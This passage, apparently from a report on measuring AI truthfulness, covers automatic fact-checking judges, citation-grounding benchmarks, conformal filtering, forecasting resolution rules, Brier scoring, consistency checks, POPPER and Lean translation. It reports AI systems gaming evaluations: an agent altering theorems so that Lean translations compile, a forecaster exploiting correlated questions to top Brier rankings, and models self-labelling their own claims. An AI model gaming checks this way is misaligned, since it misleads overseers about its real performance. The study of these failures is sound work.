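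The 16 errors that the student and the model shared are harder to fix. The procedure sends only disagreements to an expert, so nobody had a reason to recheck these sentences, and all 16 errors remained. Together with the four new errors, they made up 20 of the 28 wrong labels left after the round. Only a different challenger could expose them. Later challengers evidently found some, since the number of wrong labels fell to 13, but all three used OpenAI models and may have missed some of the same errors.

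The researchers published this breakdown only for the first round, which had the weakest challenger. A stronger challenger makes fewer mistakes but could defend them better. The researchers also tested a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if both the student and a second model agreed. Accuracy rose from 86 to 88 percent in round 2 and fell from 90.9 to 90.2 percent in round 3. To limit drift in future versions, they plan to keep monitoring accuracy on hidden sentences and to bring experts back whenever updates have changed more than 5 percent of the labels.

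The ordinary sentences have no known answers to compare the labels with. Students who rechecked the labels a month later gave the same verdict 92.7 percent of the time. But they could see all the models' verdicts and reasons while rechecking, so their consistency isn't independent evidence that the labels are right.

### How accurate are automatic judges?

DeepFact-Eval, the judge the researchers built, reads the whole report for context before checking a sentence, then sends up to five search queries at a time. It summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about each one to recover details the summary left out. If it still lacks enough evidence, it can search once more. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, its labels matched the final benchmark's for 83.4 percent of sentences. SAFE, also using GPT-4.1, matched 55.9 percent, and VeriScore matched 52.5 percent.

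About 60 percent of the sentences were labeled "supported", so a program that accepted every sentence would have been more accurate than both SAFE and VeriScore. The comparison puts them at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they judge small claims and the researchers rejected a whole sentence if any claim in it failed. SAFE accepted 41 percent of the supported sentences. A judge that accepts 80 percent of true claims would also accept about 41 percent of them if each sentence contained four claims and the judge's errors were independent. SAFE's accuracy on single claims may therefore be considerably higher than 56 percent.

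Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes, which affects the scores they produce. The table below applies three judges' published error rates to an imaginary report with 100 sentences, 60 of which are supported. GPT-Researcher is a program that writes research reports, and DeepFact adapted it to check them.

| Judge | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences accepted | Report's score |
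|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 24 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 32% |
| GPT-Researcher | 59 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 89% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 53 of 60 | 9 of 40 | 62% |

SAFE usually rejects a sentence when its search fails, while GPT-Researcher tends to accept any sentence on roughly the right topic, so the same report would get a very low score from SAFE and a very high one from GPT-Researcher. DeepFact-Eval gets 16 of 100 verdicts wrong, but its score is still close to the correct 60 percent because it wrongly accepts about as many sentences as it wrongly rejects.

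DeepFact-Eval had an advantage over the other judges. It was the challenger in rounds 2 and 3, and the students adopted some of the final labels because of its challenges. SAFE and VeriScore couldn't contest any labels. SmolAgents could in round 1 but still scored only 68.8 percent, so the advantage doesn't explain the whole gap.

Results on other researchers' datasets are better evidence, because DeepFact-Eval did not influence their labels. It agreed with 84.6 percent of the labels in SciFact, 82 percent in Factcheck-Bench and 55 percent in ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. DeepFact argues that many of the disagreements were due to faults in the datasets. Experts relabelled 30 of the disputed ExpertQA claims without seeing the dataset's label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict, and their labels matched DeepFact-Eval's verdict in 28 cases.

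On SciFact, the researchers raised DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy to 94.7 percent after reviewing its 29 disagreements with the dataset's labels. They attributed 12 to evidence that did not match the label. Experts could settle only 10 of the other 17, and sided with DeepFact-Eval in four. The estimate assumes the same proportion applies to all 17. Like the SAFE researchers two years earlier, they rechecked only disagreements, so the revised accuracy could rise but not fall.

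This kind of checking is also expensive. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per sentence, or $116 for a report with 100 sentences to check. Checking ten related sentences together cuts the cost to $0.21 per sentence but lowers accuracy to 76.3 percent.

### Checking an answer against its own citations

The evidence can also come from the chatbot itself. HalluHard, a benchmark Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tells models to put a citation next to each factual claim. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research findings and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers.

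For the first three subjects, the judge checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports what the chatbot wrote. One claim in the paper cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but says its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when SimpleQA's designers required answers that don't change over time. A checker who confirmed only that the source exists would have missed the mistake.

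To catch such cases, the judge can read at most two web pages and one PDF after each search, and it selects the most relevant passages. It runs at most five searches and stops earlier if it has enough evidence. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so a separate judge looks for software packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist.

The best system Fan and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2 percent. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search had a rate of 38.2 percent. Without search, the rate was 60.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

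The average combines rates with two different denominators. For law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of cited claims that fail either check, based on a sample of up to five claims per answer. For programming, it is the share of answers with at least one invented package, function or command. Claims without a citation don't count.

On the research questions, web search solved one problem much better than the other. The judge automatically fails a claim's content if its source fails, so subtracting the two published rates gives the approximate share of claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

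| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Real source, but no support for the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 45.7% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 45.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.5% | 29.5% |

Both models made up or misdescribed far fewer sources when they could search. But GPT-5.2 Thinking cited real sources that didn't support its claims just as often with search as without it, so a user who clicks on a link and finds a real paper on the right topic has learned little about whether the claim is correct. Fan and colleagues noted that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedia pages, which may explain why search helped Claude more.

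Errors also built up during conversations. On the subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later answers. Depending on the model, between 4 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions came up again later.

HalluHard's hallucination rate measures groundedness, not the share of statements that are false. The judge fails a claim if the source supports only part of it or if any detail of the citation is wrong, so a true statement can count as a hallucination. In one case, the judge rejected a reference because the chatbot gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645.

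Fan and colleagues compared their judge with two postgraduate students on about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The students needed around ten hours, because they had to understand the papers first. They agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim 92.5 percent of the time. Fan's judge agreed with their consensus 87.9 percent of the time, and SAFE agreed with it 81.8 percent of the time. With so few claims, the difference is about seven verdicts. In half the cases that Fan's judge got right and SAFE got wrong, SAFE had lacked the context it needed. In the other half, the judges differed in how strictly they read the wording, which was also the main reason the students disagreed.

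Because the judge has an error rate of 12 percent, a measured hallucination rate of 30 percent could mean a real rate anywhere from 18 percent, if all the errors were false alarms, to 42 percent, if they were all missed hallucinations. The judge made mistakes in both directions, so the real rate is probably nearer the middle. The ranking of models is more reliable than the rate itself, provided the judge treats all models alike.

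For legal claims, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 86 percent of its verdicts on content. The reviewer saw each decision before assessing it, as the students in DeepFact saw the models' arguments, so the agreement may be a little higher than it would have been in an independent check.

### Dropping claims until the rest pass

If a judge can't determine for certain which claims are wrong, a developer can remove the most doubtful ones before the user sees the answer. Conformal filtering does this with a stated error rate. The developer might require that at least 95 percent of filtered answers contain no unsupported claim. The target applies to whole answers, so an answer with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim fails.

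Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on systems that search Wikipedia up to three times before answering a question. Each claim *c* gets a score based on the question *x* and the retrieved documents *d*:

R(c) = the highest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d) over all documents, or 0 if that is negative.

Here "sim" measures how close two texts are in meaning. A claim scores high if a document resembles both the question and the claim.

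The developer then finds a cut-off using calibration questions whose claims already have labels. For each calibration answer, a program works out the lowest cut-off that leaves only supported claims. Suppose an answer about Hillary claims that he climbed Everest in 1953 (score 0.62), was from Australia (0.55) and died aged 88 (0.41). The cut-off has to be just above 0.55 to remove the false claim, and this also removes the true claim about his age.

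With n calibration answers and a permitted error rate α, the program sorts their cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Rehman and Yeh had 30 calibration answers. For a 90 percent target, 31 × 0.9 = 27.9, so the program uses the 28th cut-off. If the new question is of the same kind as the calibration questions, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the order, so the chance that the 28th is high enough is at least 28 ÷ 31, or 90.3 percent. For a 95 percent target, the program must use the 30th and highest cut-off, so a single difficult calibration question determines how much the program removes from every other answer.

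Rehman and Yeh tested two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on three sets of 60 questions. Without filtering, 56 to 76 percent of answers were fully supported. With the 90 percent target, the range was 88.7 to 91.3 percent, so some of the six combinations of model and question set fell slightly short. All six met the 95 percent target, with 95.8 to 97.2 percent of answers fully supported.

Most of this improvement came from deleting claims. At the 95 percent target, the filter kept 4 to 31 percent of the claims and left 49 to 90 percent of answers empty. An empty answer contains no unsupported claim, so it counts as a success. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fewer than one in ten answers had any claims left, and only 72 percent of those answers were fully supported.

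On those search queries, a stricter filter didn't make the remaining text more reliable. As the target rose from 80 to 95 percent, the share of remaining claims with support fell from 87 to 82 percent. On trivia questions, the same model's share rose from 90 to 97 percent. The score measures closeness in meaning, which is only loosely related to truth. The false claim "Hillary was from Australia" is close in meaning to a document that says he was from New Zealand, so it could easily score higher than a true claim on a less prominent topic.

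The guarantee depends on two assumptions. New questions must resemble the calibration questions, so a cut-off set on trivia questions may not work for medical advice. The labels on the calibration claims must also be correct. In Rehman and Yeh's tests, Llama and GPT-4o-mini each split their own answers into claims and labelled those claims, using the reference answer and the retrieved documents.

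If a model wrongly accepts one of its own false claims during calibration, the cut-off will be too low. Its labels on the test questions will tend not to show the problem, because it is likely to accept similar false claims there. Suppose the model labels 95 percent of answers fully supported but misses an unsupported claim in 8 percent of those. The true rate would be about 87 percent, and no calculation based on the same labels could reveal the difference. Rehman and Yeh acknowledged that systematic labelling errors can weaken the guarantee. Human labels would remove the model's bias towards its own answers, but specialists working alone would also make many errors on research reports like those in DeepFact.

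## Can vague, general or forward-looking statements be restated as tests?

Many vague, general or forward-looking statements can be restated as tests, but the result applies only to the restated version. Two careful people can restate the same sentence so differently that the same data support one version and contradict the other. Predictions are the easiest to restate, because testers can agree on the wording before anyone knows the outcome. Statistics can make it very reliable to test a general hypothesis once it has been restated, and proof checkers can do the same for mathematical statements. Many of the remaining errors occur earlier, when a person or a model turns the original statement into something testable.

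### One claim, two tests

Suppose a chatbot tells a manager that remote work makes firms less productive. To check this, someone has to choose which firms to look at (the population), what counts as productivity (the measure), what to compare remote firms with, and over what period. One possible result is:

> From 2021 to 2024, sales per hour worked fell by at least 2 percent at British consulting firms that closed their offices in 2022, relative to similar firms that kept theirs.

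Another version keeps everything except the measure, which becomes sales per pound of total costs. Suppose neither measure changed at the firms that kept their offices, and the average firm that closed its office had these invented figures:

| | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £20.0 million | £19.4 million | −3% |
| Hours worked | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0% |
| Total costs | £16.0 million | £14.8 million | −7.5% |
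| Sales per hour worked | £100 | £97 | −3% |
| Sales per pound of costs | £1.25 | £1.31 | +4.9% |

The per-hour test supports the chatbot's claim and the per-pound test contradicts it. Both tests are defensible, since economists measure productivity either per hour of work or relative to everything a firm uses.

The per-hour test leaves out the £1.2 million the firm saved, while the per-pound test could record a gain from lower rent even if everyone worked more slowly. Neither covers other industries, firms whose staff come in two days a week, or slow effects such as how well new employees learn the job. They also don't fully test the causal claim in the word "makes", because firms that closed their offices may already have been in trouble. An experiment that randomly assigned employees to work from home would deal with that problem, but it would compare employees within a firm rather than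 whole firms.

A checker should therefore publish the test with the verdict. If several reasonable versions of the test give the same result, the original claim is better supported. Here they give different results, so the fairest verdict is that the claim depends on what the manager means by "productive". Choosing the better measure is a question of construct validity (whether a measure captures the intended concept), which more data on the same firms wouldn't settle.

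Language models also differ from one another in how they make these choices. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 293 questions from the betting market Polymarket and the same news articles. For each question, a model had to write a smaller yes-or-no question whose answer would help to predict the larger one. Among pairs of smaller questions with very similar wording, 24 percent got opposite answers. When both questions in such a pair contained a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed 84 percent of the time. An AI agent supplied the answers, and a human check found about 97 percent of them correct, so the agent's mistakes can explain only about 6 of the 24 percentage points.

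One of the larger questions was whether jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one about whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and charges followed on 29 October. With a deadline of 27 October, the answer to Claude's question would have been yes and the answer to DeepSeek's would have been no.

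### Rules that settle a prediction

Forecasters decide in advance which observation will settle a prediction and write this down as resolution criteria. For each question, *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of practice environments for AI forecasters, specifies the exact event, the source that will measure it, and the date. For example, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Their criteria named an official announcement from the Ukrainian parliament as the source and required the person's full name.

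A common way to find gaps in a question's wording is the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knows everything that will happen, but can't read your mind, could answer it without asking what you meant. Dai and colleagues give "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" as an example of a bad question. It fails the test because the clairvoyant would have to ask which signs count. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used a much clearer question, asking whether battery-electric cars would make up at least 6.5 percent of new car registrations in Italy in November 2025.

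A question can pass this test and still be impossible to settle, because a clairvoyant would know facts that nobody will publish. An expert who checked 100 of Bosse and colleagues' questions found three that had to be cancelled, all for lack of data. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the criteria didn't publish the figures for the other two.

Predictions about AI progress are also hard to test because the way progress is measured can change before the prediction can be checked. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) points out that every forecast with a date depends on earlier choices about what to measure and how. Testing "AI will match human experts by 2030" would require a named benchmark, a fixed version of it and a rule for what happens if its owners replace the questions.

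People who bet on predictions have a strong reason to read the rules closely, but they still end up in disputes. On Polymarket, a question can go through clarifications and challenges, and *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) lists "unknown", which pays both sides half, among the normal final outcomes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that language models were poor at predicting from the rules alone which questions would lead to a dispute, but reliable at judging existing disputes. This suggests that many ambiguities become visible only when something happens that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee.

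### Scoring a probability

A forecast that rain has an 80 percent chance isn't false if the day stays dry. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, therefore asked models for probabilities instead of the most likely outcome. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score. For one question it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Testers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better.

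Suppose eight out of ten events happen, and three forecasters each give the same probability for all ten:

| Stated probability | Score for each of the 8 events | Score for each of the 2 non-events | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who said 80 percent scores best, and in this case too much caution lowers the score as much as too much confidence. In general, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Many short-answer tests mark answers as right or wrong, which does not reward stating one's true confidence in this way.

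A Brier score, where lower is better, is hard to interpret without knowing the questions. Always answering 50 percent gives 0.25, and so does the best possible forecast of a fair coin. In Bosse and colleagues' set, 29 percent of the events happened, so a program that always answered 29 percent would have scored about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.195 on Dai and colleagues' questions, where the median market price scored 0.116. The newer model isn't necessarily a worse forecaster, because it answered different questions with different information.

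Testers also need a lot of questions to tell forecasters apart. If every event has a true chance of 70 percent, a forecaster who says 70 percent will on average beat one who says 60 percent by only 0.01 on the Brier score. It takes about 340 independent questions for that gap to be twice its standard error. Questions about the same election or war aren't independent, so luck affects the results more. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a forecaster could exploit this by treating one candidate in a close election as certain to win and adjusting its other political forecasts to match. It would get an excellent score about half the time, which would give it a better chance of coming first than honest forecasts would.

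### Questions written by machines

Writing good criteria takes people a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Bosse and colleagues started with 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access proposed questions based on these texts, and other agents added precise criteria. A third group of agents rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could settle it later. Only 1,499 of 14,073 questions got the top rating on all three and remained after duplicates were removed.

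The events were due between October and December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and one running on Claude Opus 4.5 was consulted when they disagreed. The expert who checked 100 questions found that the agents had answered two incorrectly and had answered two others that should have been cancelled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of their questions need cancelling (plausible range 1 to 8 percent), compared with about 8 percent on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions.

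Outside forecasters rejected 12 of 149 questions (8 percent) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another 25 as trivial or uninteresting. It makes sense that more questions look faulty in advance than have to be cancelled, because a flawed question can still have a clear outcome.

The automatic judges have trouble telling when an event hasn't happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. That reasoning works for an American attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported, but not for an entry in an obscure database. The Gemini agents also never proposed cancelling a question. All five cancellations in the full set came from Claude Opus 4.5.

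Chandak and colleagues avoided the wait by writing questions about events that had happened since the model they wanted to test was trained. DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and a second model rejected 60 percent of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. Of the questions the second model selected from the rest, over 40 percent contained their own answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Chandak and colleagues kept 7 percent of the original questions, though they dropped many for reasons other than faults, such as having a numerical answer. A model that could read the source article answered 95 percent of the final questions correctly.

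Questions written after an event can be unrealistic. Paleka and colleagues pointed out that newspapers mostly report things that happened, and that some of these are too specific for anyone to have asked about beforehand. One question in an earlier dataset by Dai and others is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of the questions in that dataset are ones nobody would have asked in advance, though they call this estimate subjective.

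The date of the test can also reveal answers. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a reasonable question in 2021. A model tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no from the fact that the testers already have it, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

Filtering can introduce a bias of its own. *FutureSim* (2026) removed questions that models still got wrong after the event, even with full web access, because the recorded answers might be wrong. This probably removed some faulty questions, but also some whose correct answers are hard to find.

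### Checking forecasts before the answer is known

Some predictions won't resolve for decades, but a model's answers to related questions can be tested for consistency before then. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed such tests in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check can't show which.

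They tested two OpenAI models on four such rules and counted how often the answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | Example or formula | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that women will and won't hold over half the US Senate seats in 2035 add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
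| Monotonicity | The total number of people who have climbed Everest can't fall between 2028 and 2032 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of B × chance of A if B happens | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The high figures for Bayes' rule are partly due to the scale. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap between the rule's two sides, so a gap of just over 0.04 was enough to count. For the negation rule, the gap had to be more than 0.2. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the large violations of the paraphrase rule.

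*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) extended the idea to ten rules and measured violations by how much money a bettor could make from them. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the same presidential election, and will trade at those prices. A bettor can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying a dollar if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The paper's measure uses a more elaborate betting rule, so that violations near 0 or 100 percent count for more. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check 58 percent of the time. A failure meant being at least as inconsistent as someone who gives 50 percent to an event and 60 percent to its opposite.

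Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy on questions that had since resolved. The best indicator of accuracy was how well forecasters followed a rule about conditional probabilities. For example, if a party has a 50 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of raising taxes if it wins, the chance that it wins and raises taxes must be 20 percent. Violations of this rule correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent forecasters tended to be slightly less accurate.

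All ten checks together correlated with accuracy at 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Error rates on an ordinary general-knowledge exam correlated with accuracy at 0.38 to 0.55. Consistency therefore seems to add some information, but part of the link exists because better models do better at most things. The comparison also covered only a few models, and newer ones have since replaced them all.

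A model's forecasts can be consistent and still be wrong. A model that answers 50 percent to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, and a model that is certain of one detailed but false story about the future could pass all ten. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. In the earlier study, telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut large negation violations from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but large paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

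Training on real outcomes has worked better. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on their news questions, and both its accuracy and its consistency on long-term questions improved. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, concludes that consistency is "a necessary diagnostic at most". A consistency check can expose an unreliable forecaster, but it isn't enough on its own to rank good ones.

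### From a general hypothesis to an experiment

A claim such as "this gene causes that disease" has no resolution date. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that tests such claims by checking their consequences. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute hypotheses rather than confirm them. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, the assumption that the claimed relationship doesn't exist.

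One language-model agent derives a measurable consequence of the statement and designs a test for it. This agent has access only to the names of the data tables and their columns, so it can't choose a test based on the results. Another model checks whether the test is relevant. A second agent then writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one found if the null hypothesis is true.

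Running many tests and reporting the best one would produce false discoveries. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, which matches the published figures, this becomes e = 0.5 ÷ √p. A small p-value gives a large e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average e-value is exactly 1.

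POPPER multiplies the e-values. The product is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes everything on each test. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, so the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten. POPPER can stop and accept the original claim as soon as the product reaches 10, which limits false acceptances to 10 percent. Until then, it can add more tests.

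Here is how it tested the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do ZAP70's protein and proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway physically interact? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70's activity vary with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
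| Do variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway? | No result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Are rare variants of ZAP70 linked to related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.8 |

Huang and colleagues don't report an e-value for the third test, but their final product of 30.8 is consistent with counting a failed test as 0.5. The product would be about 61 without that penalty, so the claim passes with or without it.

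To measure false acceptances, they shuffled the columns of their data, which destroys any real relationships. They also measured how often POPPER accepted claims that earlier research supported:

| Set of claims | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | False claims accepted without the relevance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench (six fields, including sociology and biology) | 10.3% | 63.8% | 13.4% |
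| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% | 30.0% |

POPPER stayed at or close to its 10 percent limit, but it failed to accept about 40 percent of the true claims. A claim that falls short of the threshold is therefore unproven rather than false. Nine computational biologists who did the interleukin-2 task had similar error rates and took almost ten times as long. With so few people, the study could have missed a substantial difference in accuracy.

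The one-in-ten guarantee holds only if every consequence the agent tests must be absent when the hypothesis is false. This condition can fail in the test of activity across tissues, because two genes can be active in the same immune cells without either one regulating the other. A correlation between them is thus weak evidence of regulation, and the conclusion can be wrong even when the p-value is correct. Testing on shuffled data probably can't expose this mistake, because shuffling also removes correlations that come from a common cause.

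Without the relevance check, POPPER accepted about a third of the false claims about genes, so the check helps, but it isn't perfect. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests and found that 77 percent followed strongly from the hypothesis, while the automatic checker passed 85 percent. In an analysis of POPPER's failures, 17 percent were due to tests that didn't follow from the hypothesis, 28 percent to tests that were unlikely to reveal anything, and 36 percent to misread p-values. The choice of model also matters. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, POPPER accepted 78 percent of the false claims about interleukin-2.

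The claim about remote work would have the same problem. An agent could correctly find that sales per hour are lower at remote firms but wrongly conclude that remote work is the reason.

### Translating mathematics into Lean

Verdicts are most reliable in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs, and a small trusted program checks every step. If a proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions it uses. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original sentence.

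*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends) attains its maximum. A correct Lean version also has to require that the set isn't empty, which mathematicians usually take for granted. Without that condition, the formal statement is false, since an empty set has no point at which a function could reach its maximum. Another mistake is to reverse the order of "there is" and "for every". The theorem states that there is one point where the function is at least as high as at every other point. The reversed version states that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true because the same point qualifies, so a system could prove it and appear to have proved the theorem.

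*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such mistakes occur by having AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation compiles if Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. To pass the paper's stricter test, it also had to be rated at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness by both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could revise its work in response to Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled. The judges rejected 67 of them, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of these were wrong, so at least 27 percent of the translations that compiled didn't match the original statement. Lean's error messages caused most of the increase in translations that compiled, but nearly half of that increase failed the faithfulness test. The agent evidently used the messages to write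 valid Lean, but sometimes changed the theorem to do so.

Newer models do much better. The judge, GPT-5.2, accepted 21 percent of its own translations, made in one attempt without tools, and 83 percent of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review of the newer models' 54 rejected translations found only four real errors, so most of the rejections were the judge's mistakes. This review may be somewhat lenient, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers and was partly judging its own work. The review also didn't check the translations that the judge had accepted.

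People also make mistakes when they translate problems into formal statements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found formal statements in a widely used benchmark that left out part of the problem, added helpful assumptions, or covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. Such changes often make a problem easier, so a system can get credit without solving the original.

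False statements are the hardest to translate when measuring truthfulness. *FaithformBench* (2026) points out that a faithful translation of a false statement has to keep the error, but translators often correct it. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2 percent) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19 percent). In one typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns) and so multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't fit. Lean rejected the step, so the program revised it until it compiled, which removed the student's mistake. An overall error rate of 3 percent would hide this problem, because most of the steps were correct.

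When an AI system proves a well-known conjecture, people can solve much of the translation problem by reading the formal statement and the definitions it relies on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, which Lean has already checked. The problem is harder when a checker has to translate thousands of different statements from chatbot answers, because nobody can read all the translations.

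One partial solution is to translate a statement several times and try to prove in Lean that the versions are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 183 pairs of accepted translations, and their programs found proofs for 113. The other 70 pairs remained undecided, because a failure to find a proof doesn't show that two statements differ. Even translations that are proved equivalent could both have left out the same condition.

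## What can be done with statements that have no agreed test?

Testers can leave out statements that have no agreed test, grade them on a scale, collect several opinions on them, write rules for judging them, or have two AI systems argue about them. These methods can make verdicts more consistent, but they may still be wrong. True sentences that leave the reader with a false belief cause the most trouble for a truthfulness score because they pass every check.

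### Six kinds of hard statement

A chatbot answering questions about Mount Everest could produce all of these:

| Kind | Example | What evidence can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague predicate | "The summit ridge is crowded in May" | How many people are on the ridge each day | How many people make a crowd |
| Value judgement | "Tenzing deserved as much credit as Hillary" | What each man did on the climb | What earns credit |
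| Counterfactual | "Without bottled oxygen, the 1953 expedition would have failed" | Whether anyone has climbed Everest without it | What would have happened to those climbers that year |
| Contested concept | "Commercial expeditions exploit local workers" | Wages, injuries and other jobs on offer | Which definition of exploitation to use |
| Advice | "You should hire a guide" | Whether guided climbers die less often | Whether the extra safety is worth the price |
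| Misleading truth | "No client of this company died on Everest last year" | Whether any client died | What readers will conclude, for example if the company took nobody there last year |

All six statements have a part that evidence can settle. Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler climbed Everest without bottled oxygen in 1978, so such a climb is possible. Their success is only weak evidence about a different team 25 years earlier. Vague statements also have clear cases. For example, two people on a ridge are not a crowd, but 300 are. Checkers need to settle the exact meaning of "crowded" only when the number is in between.

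The share of a chatbot's output that can't be verified depends on what people ask for. In the Microsoft Copilot answers that Metropolitansky and Larson studied, about 37 percent of sentences contained no verifiable facts. Some of these were probably introductions or offers of further help, so the share of opinions and advice was lower. Song and colleagues found almost no verifiable claims in GPT-4's short stories. Neither study shows how common true but misleading statements are, because these count as verifiable.

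### Is an untestable statement meaningless?

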